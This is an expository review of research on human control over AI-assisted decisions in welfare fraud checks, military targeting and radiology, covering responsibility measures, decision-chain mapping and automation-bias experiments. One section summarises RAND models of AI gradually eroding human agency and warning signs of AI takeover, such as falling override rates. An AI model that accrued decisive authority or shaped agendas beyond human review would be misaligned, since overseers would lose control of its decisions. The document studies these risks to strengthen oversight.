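Douer and Meyer predict scores before a system is built by using signal detection theory, which describes how well a person or machine can tell a real target from something that resembles one. They assume that the person and the machine observe different, unrelated features of the object and work toward the same outcomes. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, the person's share falls below 20 per cent, and when it is three times as sensitive, the share is close to zero. A person in the loop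 and a person on the loop can score the same, largely because the model ignores time and the difference between acting and staying passive. But if the operator stops paying attention, a system with a person in the loop attacks nothing, while one with a person on the loop attacks everything it has classified as a target.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on 60 students in Tel Aviv. The students acted as quality inspectors, judging items shown as rectangles. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed a system's verdict. The less accurate system classified 69 per cent of items correctly and the more accurate one 87 per cent. The researchers set the overlap so that each student, working alone, could do about as well as one system or the other. Each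 student judged 100 items with each system.

| Student's own accuracy | System's accuracy | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | 69% | 77% |
| Lower | Higher | 12% | 46% |
| Higher | Lower | 87% | 85% |
| Higher | Higher | 47% | 60% |

The largest gap is in the second row. Less accurate students with the better system intervened far more than they should have, apparently because they overrated their own judgment. They would have done better by following the light every time. A second experiment with 30 students found a similar gap, 43 per cent against a predicted 12 per cent. Greater human influence made these decisions worse, so the score alone does not show whether human control is good or bad.

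The students also rated how much they had contributed, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares across the six conditions in the two experiments. But six averages can correlate strongly even if many individuals misjudge themselves, and the ratings depended more on how good the students thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. Caseworkers may have a much poorer idea of their own influence, because they seldom find out whether they were right, while the students were told after every item.

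### Scoring a single decision

Entropy describes a pattern over many decisions, so it cannot score the single decision that investigators usually have. In 2011 UBS lost more than $2 billion through unauthorised trading, and its chief executive resigned. An inquiry found that staff had not acted on a warning from the bank's internal risk systems. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, use the case to ask whether people should always answer for ignoring a warning, given how many false alarms such systems produce.

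They propose two measures for single events. The first compares the probabilities a rational person would reach from the system's information alone, from their own information alone, and from all the available evidence. The closer the probabilities based on all the evidence are to those based on the system's information, the smaller the person's share in forming the judgment. The second measure rates how reasonable the chosen action was, given what the person knew at the time. It equals e raised to the expected value of the chosen action, divided by e raised to the expected value of the best action. The best action scores 100 per cent, and an action with an expected value one unit lower scores 37 per cent.

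Judging people by what they knew at the time is useful in any inquiry because it guards against hindsight. The exact score is harder to defend because it depends on the units. Doubling every value would leave the ranking of the actions unchanged but reduce the score from 37 per cent to 14 per cent.

Other researchers compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), an agent's degree of responsibility depends on how much less likely the outcome would have been under the best alternative action, together with a condition on what the agent knew. A caseworker who approves everything contributes nothing by the entropy measure, but may bear a large share of the responsibility for each wrongful suspension by this counterfactual measure, because dismissing the flag would have prevented it. *Causal Responsibility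 Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) also adjusts blame for what each party could know and for the burden of deciding differently. That burden is important for someone with three minutes per file, who could have found the error only by spending time the job did not allow.

### What the person is able to alter

The measures so far need data on decisions. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies a system by its design, using an idea from the theory of computation. An "oracle machine" is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source, and continue with the answer. The paper treats the software as the program and the person as the source, without assuming that the person is right or even consistent. A question counts as a "real query" only if the answer affects which outputs remain possible. Otherwise, the person cannot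 change the result.

The paper's example is a route planner. In trivial monitoring, the planner computes one route without consulting the driver, who can only accept or reject it. Technically, the software defines a total function. In an endpoint action, the planner offers several routes and the driver picks one. This is a many-one reduction, with one real query at the end. In an involved interaction, the driver says they want to visit their sibling, and the planner asks when they are travelling, what they need to bring and who is coming, basing each question on the last answer. It may end by suggesting the train, or a date nearer the sibling's birthday. This is a Turing reduction, which allows any number of real queries.

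Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because the person can correct the process before it finishes and can learn something from each question about what the software is doing. They admit that the classes are hard to tell apart in practice. Twenty yes-or-no questions fixed in advance are formally almost the same as one choice from a list of about a million options, though a person could only use the questions. A system can also be built to ignore the person's answer to a real question.

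A system can also change class once people start using it. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, sold scores to banks, which formally decided whom to lend to. In 2023 the EU's highest court treated the score itself as an automated decision, because the banks relied on it so heavily. Chiodo and colleagues read the case as an endpoint action that had slipped back into trivial monitoring. They suggest that the software could have prompted the bank with questions along the way, such as whether an applicant's postcode was relevant. That might have helped, although a bank in a hurry can give standard answers to those questions too.

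The classification has a weakness when applied to military control because its definitions do not count stopping the process as an outcome. A commander who can only accept or refuse a proposed strike is therefore a trivial monitor, like the driver with one route. Yet refusal is the outcome that matters most to the people at the target, and all Petrov did was refuse to pass on an alarm. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that stopping a machine can be a crucial safety role. In the welfare case, the class depends on how the system's task is worded. Dismissing a flag counts as a mere stop if the task is to suspend payments, but as a real choice if the task is to decide whether to suspend or continue them.

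They pair the three classes with five types of failure. The machine can fail, for example by producing biased output. The workflow can leave the person too little time or power. The interface can be incomprehensible or incomplete. The person can be tired, biased or afraid to object. Outside pressures, such as bad laws or a poor safety culture, can undermine all of these. The list came from ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups, whose developers often dismissed anything beyond a technical fault as "human error".

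The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame shows how several types combine. The detection system sent the monitoring office the word "fire" without the exact location. French alarms do not call the fire brigade automatically, so the employee on duty, alone and on his third day, had to send a guard on a six-minute climb to check. The guard went up to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then rang his manager, who did not answer. More than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the brigade. A description of the employee's formal powers would have revealed no problem, because he could have called the brigade at any moment.

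More interaction between a person and a machine makes it harder to tell whose contribution caused a bad result, so Chiodo and colleagues see an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. More interaction also takes time. If the fraud model asked five questions about each of its 60 claims an hour, and each question took two minutes to answer, the agency would again need ten caseworkers. Three caseworkers would probably click through the extra questions quickly.

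### Whose votes decide

Some decisions are made by a group, such as a targeting board or an appeals panel. In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) apply social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. Their model centres on decisive coalitions, groups whose members can settle the outcome if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would stop it being decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

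On a hypothetical panel of five people who decide by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, which makes ten possible coalitions. If AI systems replace two members, only one of the ten is entirely human, so the three remaining people can prevail without an AI vote only if they all agree. Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement. They use the term disenfranchisement when people leave the process without being replaced, for instance because the agency cuts the panel from five people to two.

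They also describe agenda control, in which AI shapes the alternatives that reach the people who vote. A standard puzzle in social choice theory shows how powerful this can be. Suppose three panel members must choose whether to suspend a payment, investigate or dismiss the case. The first prefers them in that order. The second prefers investigating, then dismissing, then suspending, and the third prefers dismissing, then suspending, then investigating. By two votes to one, suspending beats investigating, investigating beats dismissing, and dismissing beats suspending. If software chooses which pair the panel votes on first, and the winner then faces the remaining option, the software can produce any of the three results, even though people cast every vote.

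The same reasoning applies to a single approver. An officer who can only accept or refuse the targets that software proposes can block any of them alone, but cannot choose a target the software has not proposed.

Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A human dictator would also satisfy this condition, so it does not by itself show that AI has taken over, and the coalition's membership matters as much as its size. The model is mainly useful for following the trend across delegations, because each small one may look reasonable by itself.

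In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests some practical warning signs: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. A falling override rate in an agency's records could mean that reviewers are catching a smaller share of the model's errors, or that the model is making fewer. In the fraud example, if caseworkers never dismiss a correct flag, they override 9 per cent of recommendations when they have ten minutes for each and 2 per cent when they have three. They would also override 2 per cent with ten minutes each if the model improved until only about one flag in 45 was wrong. Seeded errors would help to distinguish the two explanations.

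### The ethical reasoning these models leave out

Calculating errors requires a correct answer that someone can check. Someone can check whether a bank record matches a claim, but there is no such answer to whether a suspension is fair or harm to civilians is excessive. A caseworker could therefore have a perfect catch rate by catching every mismatched record, without considering whether any suspension was fair.

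Douer and Meyer's model represents values as numbers fixed beforehand, such as a very large penalty for attacking a civilian. The person in the model works out which action has the best expected payoff and never asks whether the penalty is right. Moral disagreement can still affect the user's share. When a machine is three times as sensitive as its user, that share is normally below 10 per cent, but it rises to between 40 and 50 per cent if their weightings of the possible mistakes differ greatly. An inspector could not tell from a share that high whether the user had moral objections or, like the students with the rectangles, was overconfident.

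Chiodo and colleagues recognise that a person's contribution may be moral, and that some decisions need a human even when a machine could supply the answer. However, they define a real query as one whose answer can change the result, and a thoughtless click can change the result just as a considered judgment can. Votes in the coalition model likewise count the same whatever the reasons behind them.

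The time calculation can include ethical reasoning. If checking a record takes three minutes and considering the effect on the household takes another seven, a caseworker with three minutes has no time for the second task. A caseworker with ten minutes has time for both, but may spend all of it on the record. A tester could check whether caseworkers consider the household by giving them two files that differ only in a morally relevant fact, such as a seriously ill child in the household, and seeing whether their decisions or stated reasons change.

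## Mapping a decision chain step by step

Before planting a mistake in a decision chain, or giving caseworkers two files that differ in one fact, a tester has to choose which step to test. To do this, experts map the chain by writing down each decision, who makes it, what that person can see, how long they have and what they can still change. Then they look for steps where review, reasoning or override seems impossible from the map alone.

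### NATO's targeting cycle

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes NATO's targeting cycle, drawing on the alliance's 2015 doctrine, courses and exercises, and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. The cycle has six phases, which overlap, and planners often return to an earlier one. Before it begins, the North Atlantic Council, made up of representatives of the member states, decides to intervene and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. Governments therefore start choosing targets before any officer looks at a particular building.

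In phase one, the joint force commander, who runs the campaign, sets military objectives and tasks, working mainly from the council's guidance, which is often vague. AI seems to contribute least in this phase. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), a policy note on AI and the law of war, finds that AI is used mostly in target development, capabilities analysis and mission execution.

Phase two, target development, produces the list of targets. Analysts can spend months studying a whole enemy system, such as an air-defence network, to find the parts that matter. They check that the intelligence on each target is correct and current. They also assess whether an attack would be lawful and serve the commander's objectives, and what would happen if the target were left alone. The commander then meets a board of legal, political and military advisers and approves, rejects or suspends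 each target. AI now labels objects and activity in video and finds patterns in intelligence. According to press reports that Dorsey cites, it also generates lists of targets for the Israeli military.

When the Pentagon set up Project Maven to automate the analysis of drone video, its analysts could process only 10 to 15 per cent of the data. A fair map therefore has to compare the software's selection with what analysts could review before it, not with an analyst who saw everything.

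Phase three is capabilities analysis. Specialists work out which weapon or non-lethal means would have the desired effect on each target, and estimate the harm to civilians. They have used software for both tasks for years, and AI models can now add predictions based on past strikes. The specialists then make recommendations. In phase four, the joint force commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to air, land, sea or special forces. The commander depends on lists and estimates that other people and their software have prepared. Maven's advice on which unit should strike also comes in this phase.

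In phase five, the assigned force repeats much of the planning in finer detail and carries out the attack. Its commander and crews have the newest sensor data, and AI can help them detect and track the target. Most of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns this phase. In phase six, staff assess whether the attack worked and was lawful, and their findings feed back into phase one. Maven now supports damage assessment, but important damage may not be visible from the air, and someone may have to visit the site to learn whether civilians died.

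### Control spread along the chain

Ekelhof argues from this description that control over targeting is spread across the whole process, so a debate about the weapon alone misses most of it. An intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told Ekelhof that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. That is one person's rough estimate, but the commander does choose from what those staff provide, and each decision limits the options for later ones. Software that selects which data analysts see, or labels a man as a combatant, can therefore affect who is attacked as much as a weapon that fires by itself.

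Research on an earlier technology supports this. Ekelhof cites a Center for Naval Analyses study of American drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan, which found that civilian casualties depended on planning and training as well as on the aircraft. Failure to address planning and training had put civilians at greater risk, even though some features of drones should have protected them.

Six phases may be too coarse for finding a weak step. In a 2020 study for UNIDIR, Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli divided the decisions behind the use of force into 24 stages. As van Diggelen and colleagues summarise them, the stages run from the political decision to go to war, through strategy and target selection, to the attack. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare them to an iceberg because only the last few cause visible harm. The 24 stages leave out choices that developers and buyers made before the war.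 A toolkit from the research project AutoPractices covers those choices by dividing the life of an AI system into nine stages, from before its development to its review, reuse or retirement. For example, an official who accepts a system that cannot show an image's age weakens every later review, but the targeting cycle does not include that official's decision.

Spreading control gives people several chances to catch an error, but it also lets each of them assume that someone else has checked. Describing control as spread can then hide the fact that nobody looked at the building that day. Ekelhof recognises both effects, and adds that AI could strengthen control by giving people a better picture of the battlefield. The article's larger limitation is that it mainly covers deliberate targeting, in which staff plan strikes in advance. Dynamic targeting follows the same steps in far less time,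 for targets that staff identify too late for the full process. An army that does both needs a map of each, because a map of the deliberate process would show lawyers, boards and days of discussion that a crew chasing a mobile launcher may never have.

### When an estimate stands in for a judgment

Dorsey traces one weakness across two phases. The proportionality rule, which forbids excessive civilian harm, requires a judgment in each case, but staff increasingly express the harm as a number. In phase three, a system might estimate that a strike will kill four civilians. By phase four, that number may have become an anchor, a first figure that people stay close to even when new information suggests a different one. The commander formally makes the decision but starts from the software's estimate.

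Some armies also use a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike needs no approval from a higher level. Suppose the cut-off is five and the true expectation is six deaths. If the software estimates four, that single error both understates the harm and keeps the strike from reaching the senior officer who might have questioned the estimate. A mapper who draws only the usual route for approvals would miss this, because the senior officer has the power to refuse a strike but can use it only if the estimate is high enough to require approval.

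A cut-off is useful because it makes staff estimate civilian deaths in the first place and refers the worst cases to more senior commanders. But a strike that falls below it is not necessarily lawful, and Dorsey worries that commanders under pressure will treat it as if it were. The note quotes an operator who told +972 Magazine that, in Gaza, the principle of proportionality "did not exist" in practice. Dorsey reasons from law, press reports and research on cognitive bias, and offers no measurements of how commanders respond to such estimates. The anchoring claim would be easy to test by giving commanders the same file with different first estimates and then the same correction.

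### Finding the decisions that need human judgment

A long chain contains hundreds of small decisions, and a mapper needs a way to pick out the ones that matter. Van Diggelen and colleagues at TNO do this in two stages. The first is an analysis of context, in which researchers and people who know the work describe how it proceeds. They ask who makes moral decisions and when, what those people need to know, what information they actually have, and how much time pressure they are under. This analysis produces scenarios in which everything goes to plan and others in which it does not.

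The second stage is a moral risk analysis. The group lists the values at stake, such as safety and privacy, and looks through each scenario for decisions that sacrifice one for another. If a robot decides to search a house for terrorists, it puts the safety of the neighbourhood above the privacy of the residents. TNO marks this as a critical decision point that a human should control. Soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians should all take part, and they need to be immersed enough in the scenario to feel the conflict.

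TNO tried this for the Dutch Ministry of Defence with an invented mission. An explosion has hit a block of flats, and nobody knows whether it was an accident or an attack. One team searches for victims while another secretly gathers intelligence on possible attackers, each with three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots. The researchers varied whether a robot worked within a soldier's sight, searched a house, helped to decide which victims needed treatment first, or lost its network connection.

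Eight soldiers experienced the mission in virtual reality, where TNO asked about their sense of control. They returned a week later to discuss the values at stake in the mission, and identified conflicts between speed and care, and between civilians' safety and their own. They also noticed that the robot's camera was only 70 centimetres off the ground and could miss victims whom a standing person would see. A list of values would not have revealed this problem, which affects whether a soldier can rely on the robot's report that a room is empty. But only soldiers labelled the values. Residents of the flats might have ranked privacy differently or marked other decisions as critical.

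The scenarios from HFM-322, a NATO research activity on human control, use a similar procedure. The analyst writes out a mission, marks the critical decision points, and then changes the conditions around them to see where control would fail. For example, an officer with a working radio link and ten minutes may be able to question a recommendation. The analyst removes the link, then halves the time, then adds civilians, and asks after each change what the officer could still find out and do. The analyst makes these changes one at a time because changing the link and the time together would hide which of them the officer needed.

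### Checking whether the person can act

The person who should exercise judgment at a decision marked as critical may not be able to. *An Exploration of Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Systems* (2019), a paper for NATO by Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, says that control has to be both informed and timely. The person needs the freedom to choose, a means of changing what the system does, and enough time to use it. They must also understand the situation and the system well enough to predict what will happen. A mapper can check each critical decision point for these factors and record any that are missing.

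When understanding is missing, the mapper should also record why. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* distinguishes ignorance of the system, automation bias, and too little knowledge of the surroundings where the system operates. Training can correct ignorance of the system, and a current image may supply the missing knowledge of the surroundings, but neither is sure to correct automation bias.

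The map should also state why the person is involved. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, which draws on four years of work by a NATO research group, lists performance, resilience, safety, legality and ethical commitments among the usual reasons for involving people. The reason determines what the person needs. A caseworker who is there to keep suspensions lawful needs the rules and the claimant's file, whereas one who is there for resilience must be able to run the process when the software fails.

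System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety method associated with the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, is more systematic. Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent, such as an innocent family going without income. They draw the chain as a control structure, with commands running down from each controller and feedback running back up. Then they take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. For the command "suspend payment" in the welfare agency's fraud check, there are four possibilities:

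- The caseworker suspends an honest claim.
- The caseworker fails to suspend a fraudulent one.
- The suspension comes too early, before the family's reply has arrived, or too late, after the money has gone.
- The suspension lasts too long, continuing after the family has proved its case.

For each of these unsafe control actions, the analysts look for causes, and missing feedback is a common one. If the agency never tells caseworkers which suspensions were overturned on appeal, they cannot learn that the model is often wrong about people with irregular earnings. The gap is easy to spot in the drawing because a command goes down and no feedback comes back. The targeting cycle has the same gap if phase six counts destroyed buildings but not dead civilians, because the staff who estimate casualties in phase three would never discover that their estimates were too low. The method produces a long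 list without probabilities, so analysts still have to decide which entries to test.

### A worked example

Ekelhof mentions that insurgents may use a hospital as a command centre, and that a week later the centre may have moved and local people returned. Suppose an army faces this problem with a small clinic. On Monday, drone footage shows armed men and no patients. On Tuesday, an analyst confirms the software's label, "command post". On Wednesday, the fighters leave and patients come back. On Thursday, the commander receives the file, which includes an estimate of two civilian deaths that the software calculated from Monday's footage. All the details in the table are invented.

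| Step and person | Evidence visible | Time available | Authority to refuse | Alternatives offered | Does refusal still change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collection: drone controller | Live video and a list of areas to watch | Hours | Can decline a task | Any area within range | Yes, the clinic goes unexamined |
| 2. Interpretation: analyst | Monday's video with its date, and the software's label | 30 minutes | Can reject the label | Change the label or request new video | Yes, the clinic leaves the list |
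| 3. Recommendation: planner | Label, location and casualty estimate | 15 minutes | Can return the file | Three weapons, ranked by software | Yes, the analyst must look again |
| **4. Approval: commander (suspected point of control loss)** | Label, estimate and top-ranked weapon, without dates | 5 minutes | Full | Approve or refuse | Yes, no strike takes place |
| 5. Strike: pilot | Live video of the roof and street | 40 seconds | Can abort on seeing civilians | Strike or abort | Yes, until the weapon is released |

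An inspector can find the weakness in this chain by asking which fact the decision depends on. The commander has to judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, which depends on whether patients have returned, and nothing on the screen shows that the estimate is three days old. The analyst knew the date but made no mistake, because the video was only a day old on Tuesday. The pilot has live video but cannot see through the roof. The commander is therefore the last person who could stop the strike for the right reason, but lacks the evidence to do so. An inspector who checked only authority would miss this, because everyone can refuse and every refusal counts.

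The remedy belongs at an earlier step than the loss of control, and giving the commander more authority would not help. The date disappears when the analyst's file passes to the planner, so the army could keep the date attached to the estimate, or make the software withdraw any estimate more than a day old.

The map suggests a hypothesis to test. Commanders who see only the summary will approve the strike about as often when patients have returned as when the clinic is still a command post. Commanders who also see the date and a current image will approve it less often than the first group when patients have returned, and at least as often when the clinic is still a command post. The test has to measure approvals in both cases because otherwise a commander who refused every strike would look like a perfect reviewer.

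A tester should also vary the time, giving some commanders five minutes and others twenty. If missing evidence is the problem, extra time alone should change little. If commanders use the extra minutes to call the analyst and ask how old the video is, time pressure matters more, and the screen less, than the map indicates. If they see the date and the patients but approve the strike anyway, the cause is something else, perhaps their trust in the software or a superior's demand for speed.

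### Work as written and work as done

The five minutes in the table are the time allowed, but a commander on the thirtieth file of a shift may spend only one minute on it, and mapping the chain won't show this. Ekelhof quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that people caught up in the daily routine can lose sight of their objectives, until the work becomes "blind target servicing". The written process would look the same after this happened.

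Informal practice can also make a step weaker or stronger than it looks in the written process. Dorsey warns that software can generate so many targets that staff under time pressure skip verification altogether, in which case the map shows a step that nobody carries out. Another step may look hopeless but work well because the commander and the analyst share an office and talk. Interviews reveal some of this, but people are reluctant to admit to shortcuts, and armies control what outsiders may publish. The Dutch Ministry of Defence cleared the information in Ekelhof's article before its release.

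Maps also go out of date because people and learning machines keep adapting to each other, which Van Diggelen and colleagues call a "wicked problem". An analyst who checks every label in the first month may, after a hundred correct ones, check only those that look odd. Meanwhile, an update may change which labels are likely to be wrong. The analyst's screen, deadline and authority would still match the map.

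## Controlled experiments on review and override

The clinic map predicts that commanders who see only a summary will approve a strike whether or not patients have returned. To test a prediction like this, an experimenter gives everyone the same cases and randomly assigns each person to get a correct recommendation, a wrong one or none. The experimenter then counts how often each group reaches the right answer.

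Leaving out any of the three conditions makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose caseworkers wrongly call 20 per cent of honest claims fraudulent when they work alone, 50 per cent when the software wrongly flags the claim, and 5 per cent when it correctly clears it. The wrong flag adds 30 percentage points to the error rate, but without the unaided group, the experimenter might attribute all 50 to the software. The group that got correct advice keeps the experimenter from mistaking refusal of all advice for good review, as in the clinic test.

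The scoring in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* shows why the baseline matters. Trainee radiologists read breast images alongside a language model's interpretation, and an answer counted as automation bias if it matched the model's wrong suggestion. This measure also counts trainees who would have made the same mistake alone, so only a comparison with unaided readings can show how much the model contributed. The experiment usefully scored how trainees classified the image separately from what they recommended doing about it, because advice can distort one without the other.

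### Not noticing, and noticing but deferring

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. They looked for omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

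In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both in 80 students. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students who had the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

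Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 2.44. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events compared with 84 for those without it, because the aid was usually right. An airline that looked only at total accuracy would have good reason to install the aid but would miss its effect on pilots' attention.

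Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. That fits the idea that people leave checking to the aid, although a correlation cannot establish whether the feeling or the errors came first.

Skitka distinguishes two possible explanations for commission errors. A student may never look at the gauge once the aid has given an instruction, or may look, see the contradiction and believe the aid anyway. The student presses the same button in both cases. In the first case, the student has failed to review the instruction, and a clearer screen or more time might help. Showing the evidence more prominently would probably achieve less in the second case, because the student has already seen it.

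### From analysing information to choosing an action

A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments to test whether people cope worse with a breakdown when the machine had been doing more of their work. It divided that work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, which correspond roughly to the steps of a decision chain. Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems from least to most automated and correlated that ranking with people's performance. A correlation of +1 means performance always improved with more automation, and −1 means it always got worse.

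While the automation worked, the average correlation was +0.51. When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, the correlation was −0.34. In the six experiments that compared a system that only gathered or analysed information with one that also chose an action, the correlation was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 when it broke down. The researchers' explanation is that choosing an action keeps a person aware of the situation, so someone who has stopped choosing is poorly prepared to take over.

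If that is right, people lose the most control when automation recommends what to do. Software that merges sensor data into a picture would leave an officer better prepared for a failure than software that also names the unit, the weapon and the line of attack. But the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and the analysis recorded whether differences were statistically significant, not how large they were. All but four of the 18 used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a complex workplace, where they think behaviour is essentially unpredictable.

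When a system breaks down completely, everyone also knows that they have to take over, but an officer reviewing bad advice, such as software marking the wrong building, gets no such signal.

In an experiment reported in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified the target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation, and the paper concludes that performance alone is a reason to leave the release to them. The faster responses suggest that these pilots were more alert, but do not show that they would have refused a target the computer had misidentified.

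### Answering before the advice arrives

An experimenter can separate deference from inattention by making sure participants notice when advice contradicts their own judgment. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. After answering, they saw a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could keep or change their answer. Anyone who changed it had already formed a view and knew that the advice contradicted it.

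People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. That chance rose to 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding. In their view, complete novices distrust the algorithm, people with slight knowledge trust it too much, and those who know more are better at judging when to rely on it.

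The curve is suggestive, but a lower rate of change is not necessarily better judgment, since changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. The end of the curve also rests on only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants, those who answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly. Confidence in one's own ability mattered too. Participants who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

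The experiment did not isolate the effect of time pressure. People changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time. But those rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the shorter time may not have caused the increase.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent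 for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

This is encouraging evidence about future officers, but it doesn't establish why they did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may be responsible, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. In their analysis, background in AI did not predict whether people followed wrong advice. The cadets also took part three years after the public did, all came from one institution, and had volunteered for a small amount of course credit. Selection or motivation could explain part of the gap.

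The study also found that cadets and the public rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to take good advice. This rejection rate is doubtful, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 45 per cent of rounds, there should be about 1,580 trials with AI advice of any kind, and the analysis contains 1,592. Keeping a correct first answer would then count as rejecting the AI's advice, and the rate would not show how often people refused useful help. The figures for wrong advice do not have this problem, because they count only people who moved from a right answer to a wrong one.

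Cadets also responded to how the adviser was described. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when they read that it had undergone extensive testing and 4.6 per cent when they read that testing was still under way. The description had little effect on the public. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, and it would be in an army that tests its systems honestly. In this experiment, however, the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets could not check the description they relied on, so an official who writes such a description can influence many later decisions without reviewing any of them.

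### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The students and cadets in these experiments were new to their tasks, but the best-known experiment on radiologists, who have years of practice, found a much larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

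| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect sizes for these drops were between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Experience helped, especially when the system suggested a grade that was too high. On the researchers' measure of how much incorrect suggestions shifted a radiologist's grades, inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0 and very experienced ones 1.2. But even the very experienced group got fewer than half of these cases right.

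A suggested grade is an interpretation of an image, and the doctor still makes the decision. Keeping the choice of action with a person, as the 2014 meta-analysis recommends, therefore does not protect that person from a wrong interpretation earlier in the chain.

The drop somewhat overstates the harm, because every reader had advice on every image. The study therefore has no unaided score, which might have been lower than 80 per cent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the results describe how doctors respond to what they believe is an AI's advice and may not carry over to a product in daily use.

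A hospital would hope for far fewer errors than 12 in 40, but rarer errors may be harder to catch. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. Rarer errors would also be harder to see in the hospital's statistics. If the very experienced readers' scores on correct and wrong suggestions stayed the same, their overall accuracy would be about 71 per cent with 12 wrong suggestions in 40 and 81 per cent with only one. A manager looking at 81 per cent would have little reason to suspect that reviewers miss more than half of the AI's mistakes.

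Experience offered more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers each examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's marks pointed to harmless features of the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable both times. However, the nine readers were split into three levels of experience, so one unusually careful expert could account for much of that result.

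In both experiments, readers could see the wrong advice on the screen and question it. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) also examines omission errors, in which readers miss a cancer that the AI failed to mark. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. For cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it.

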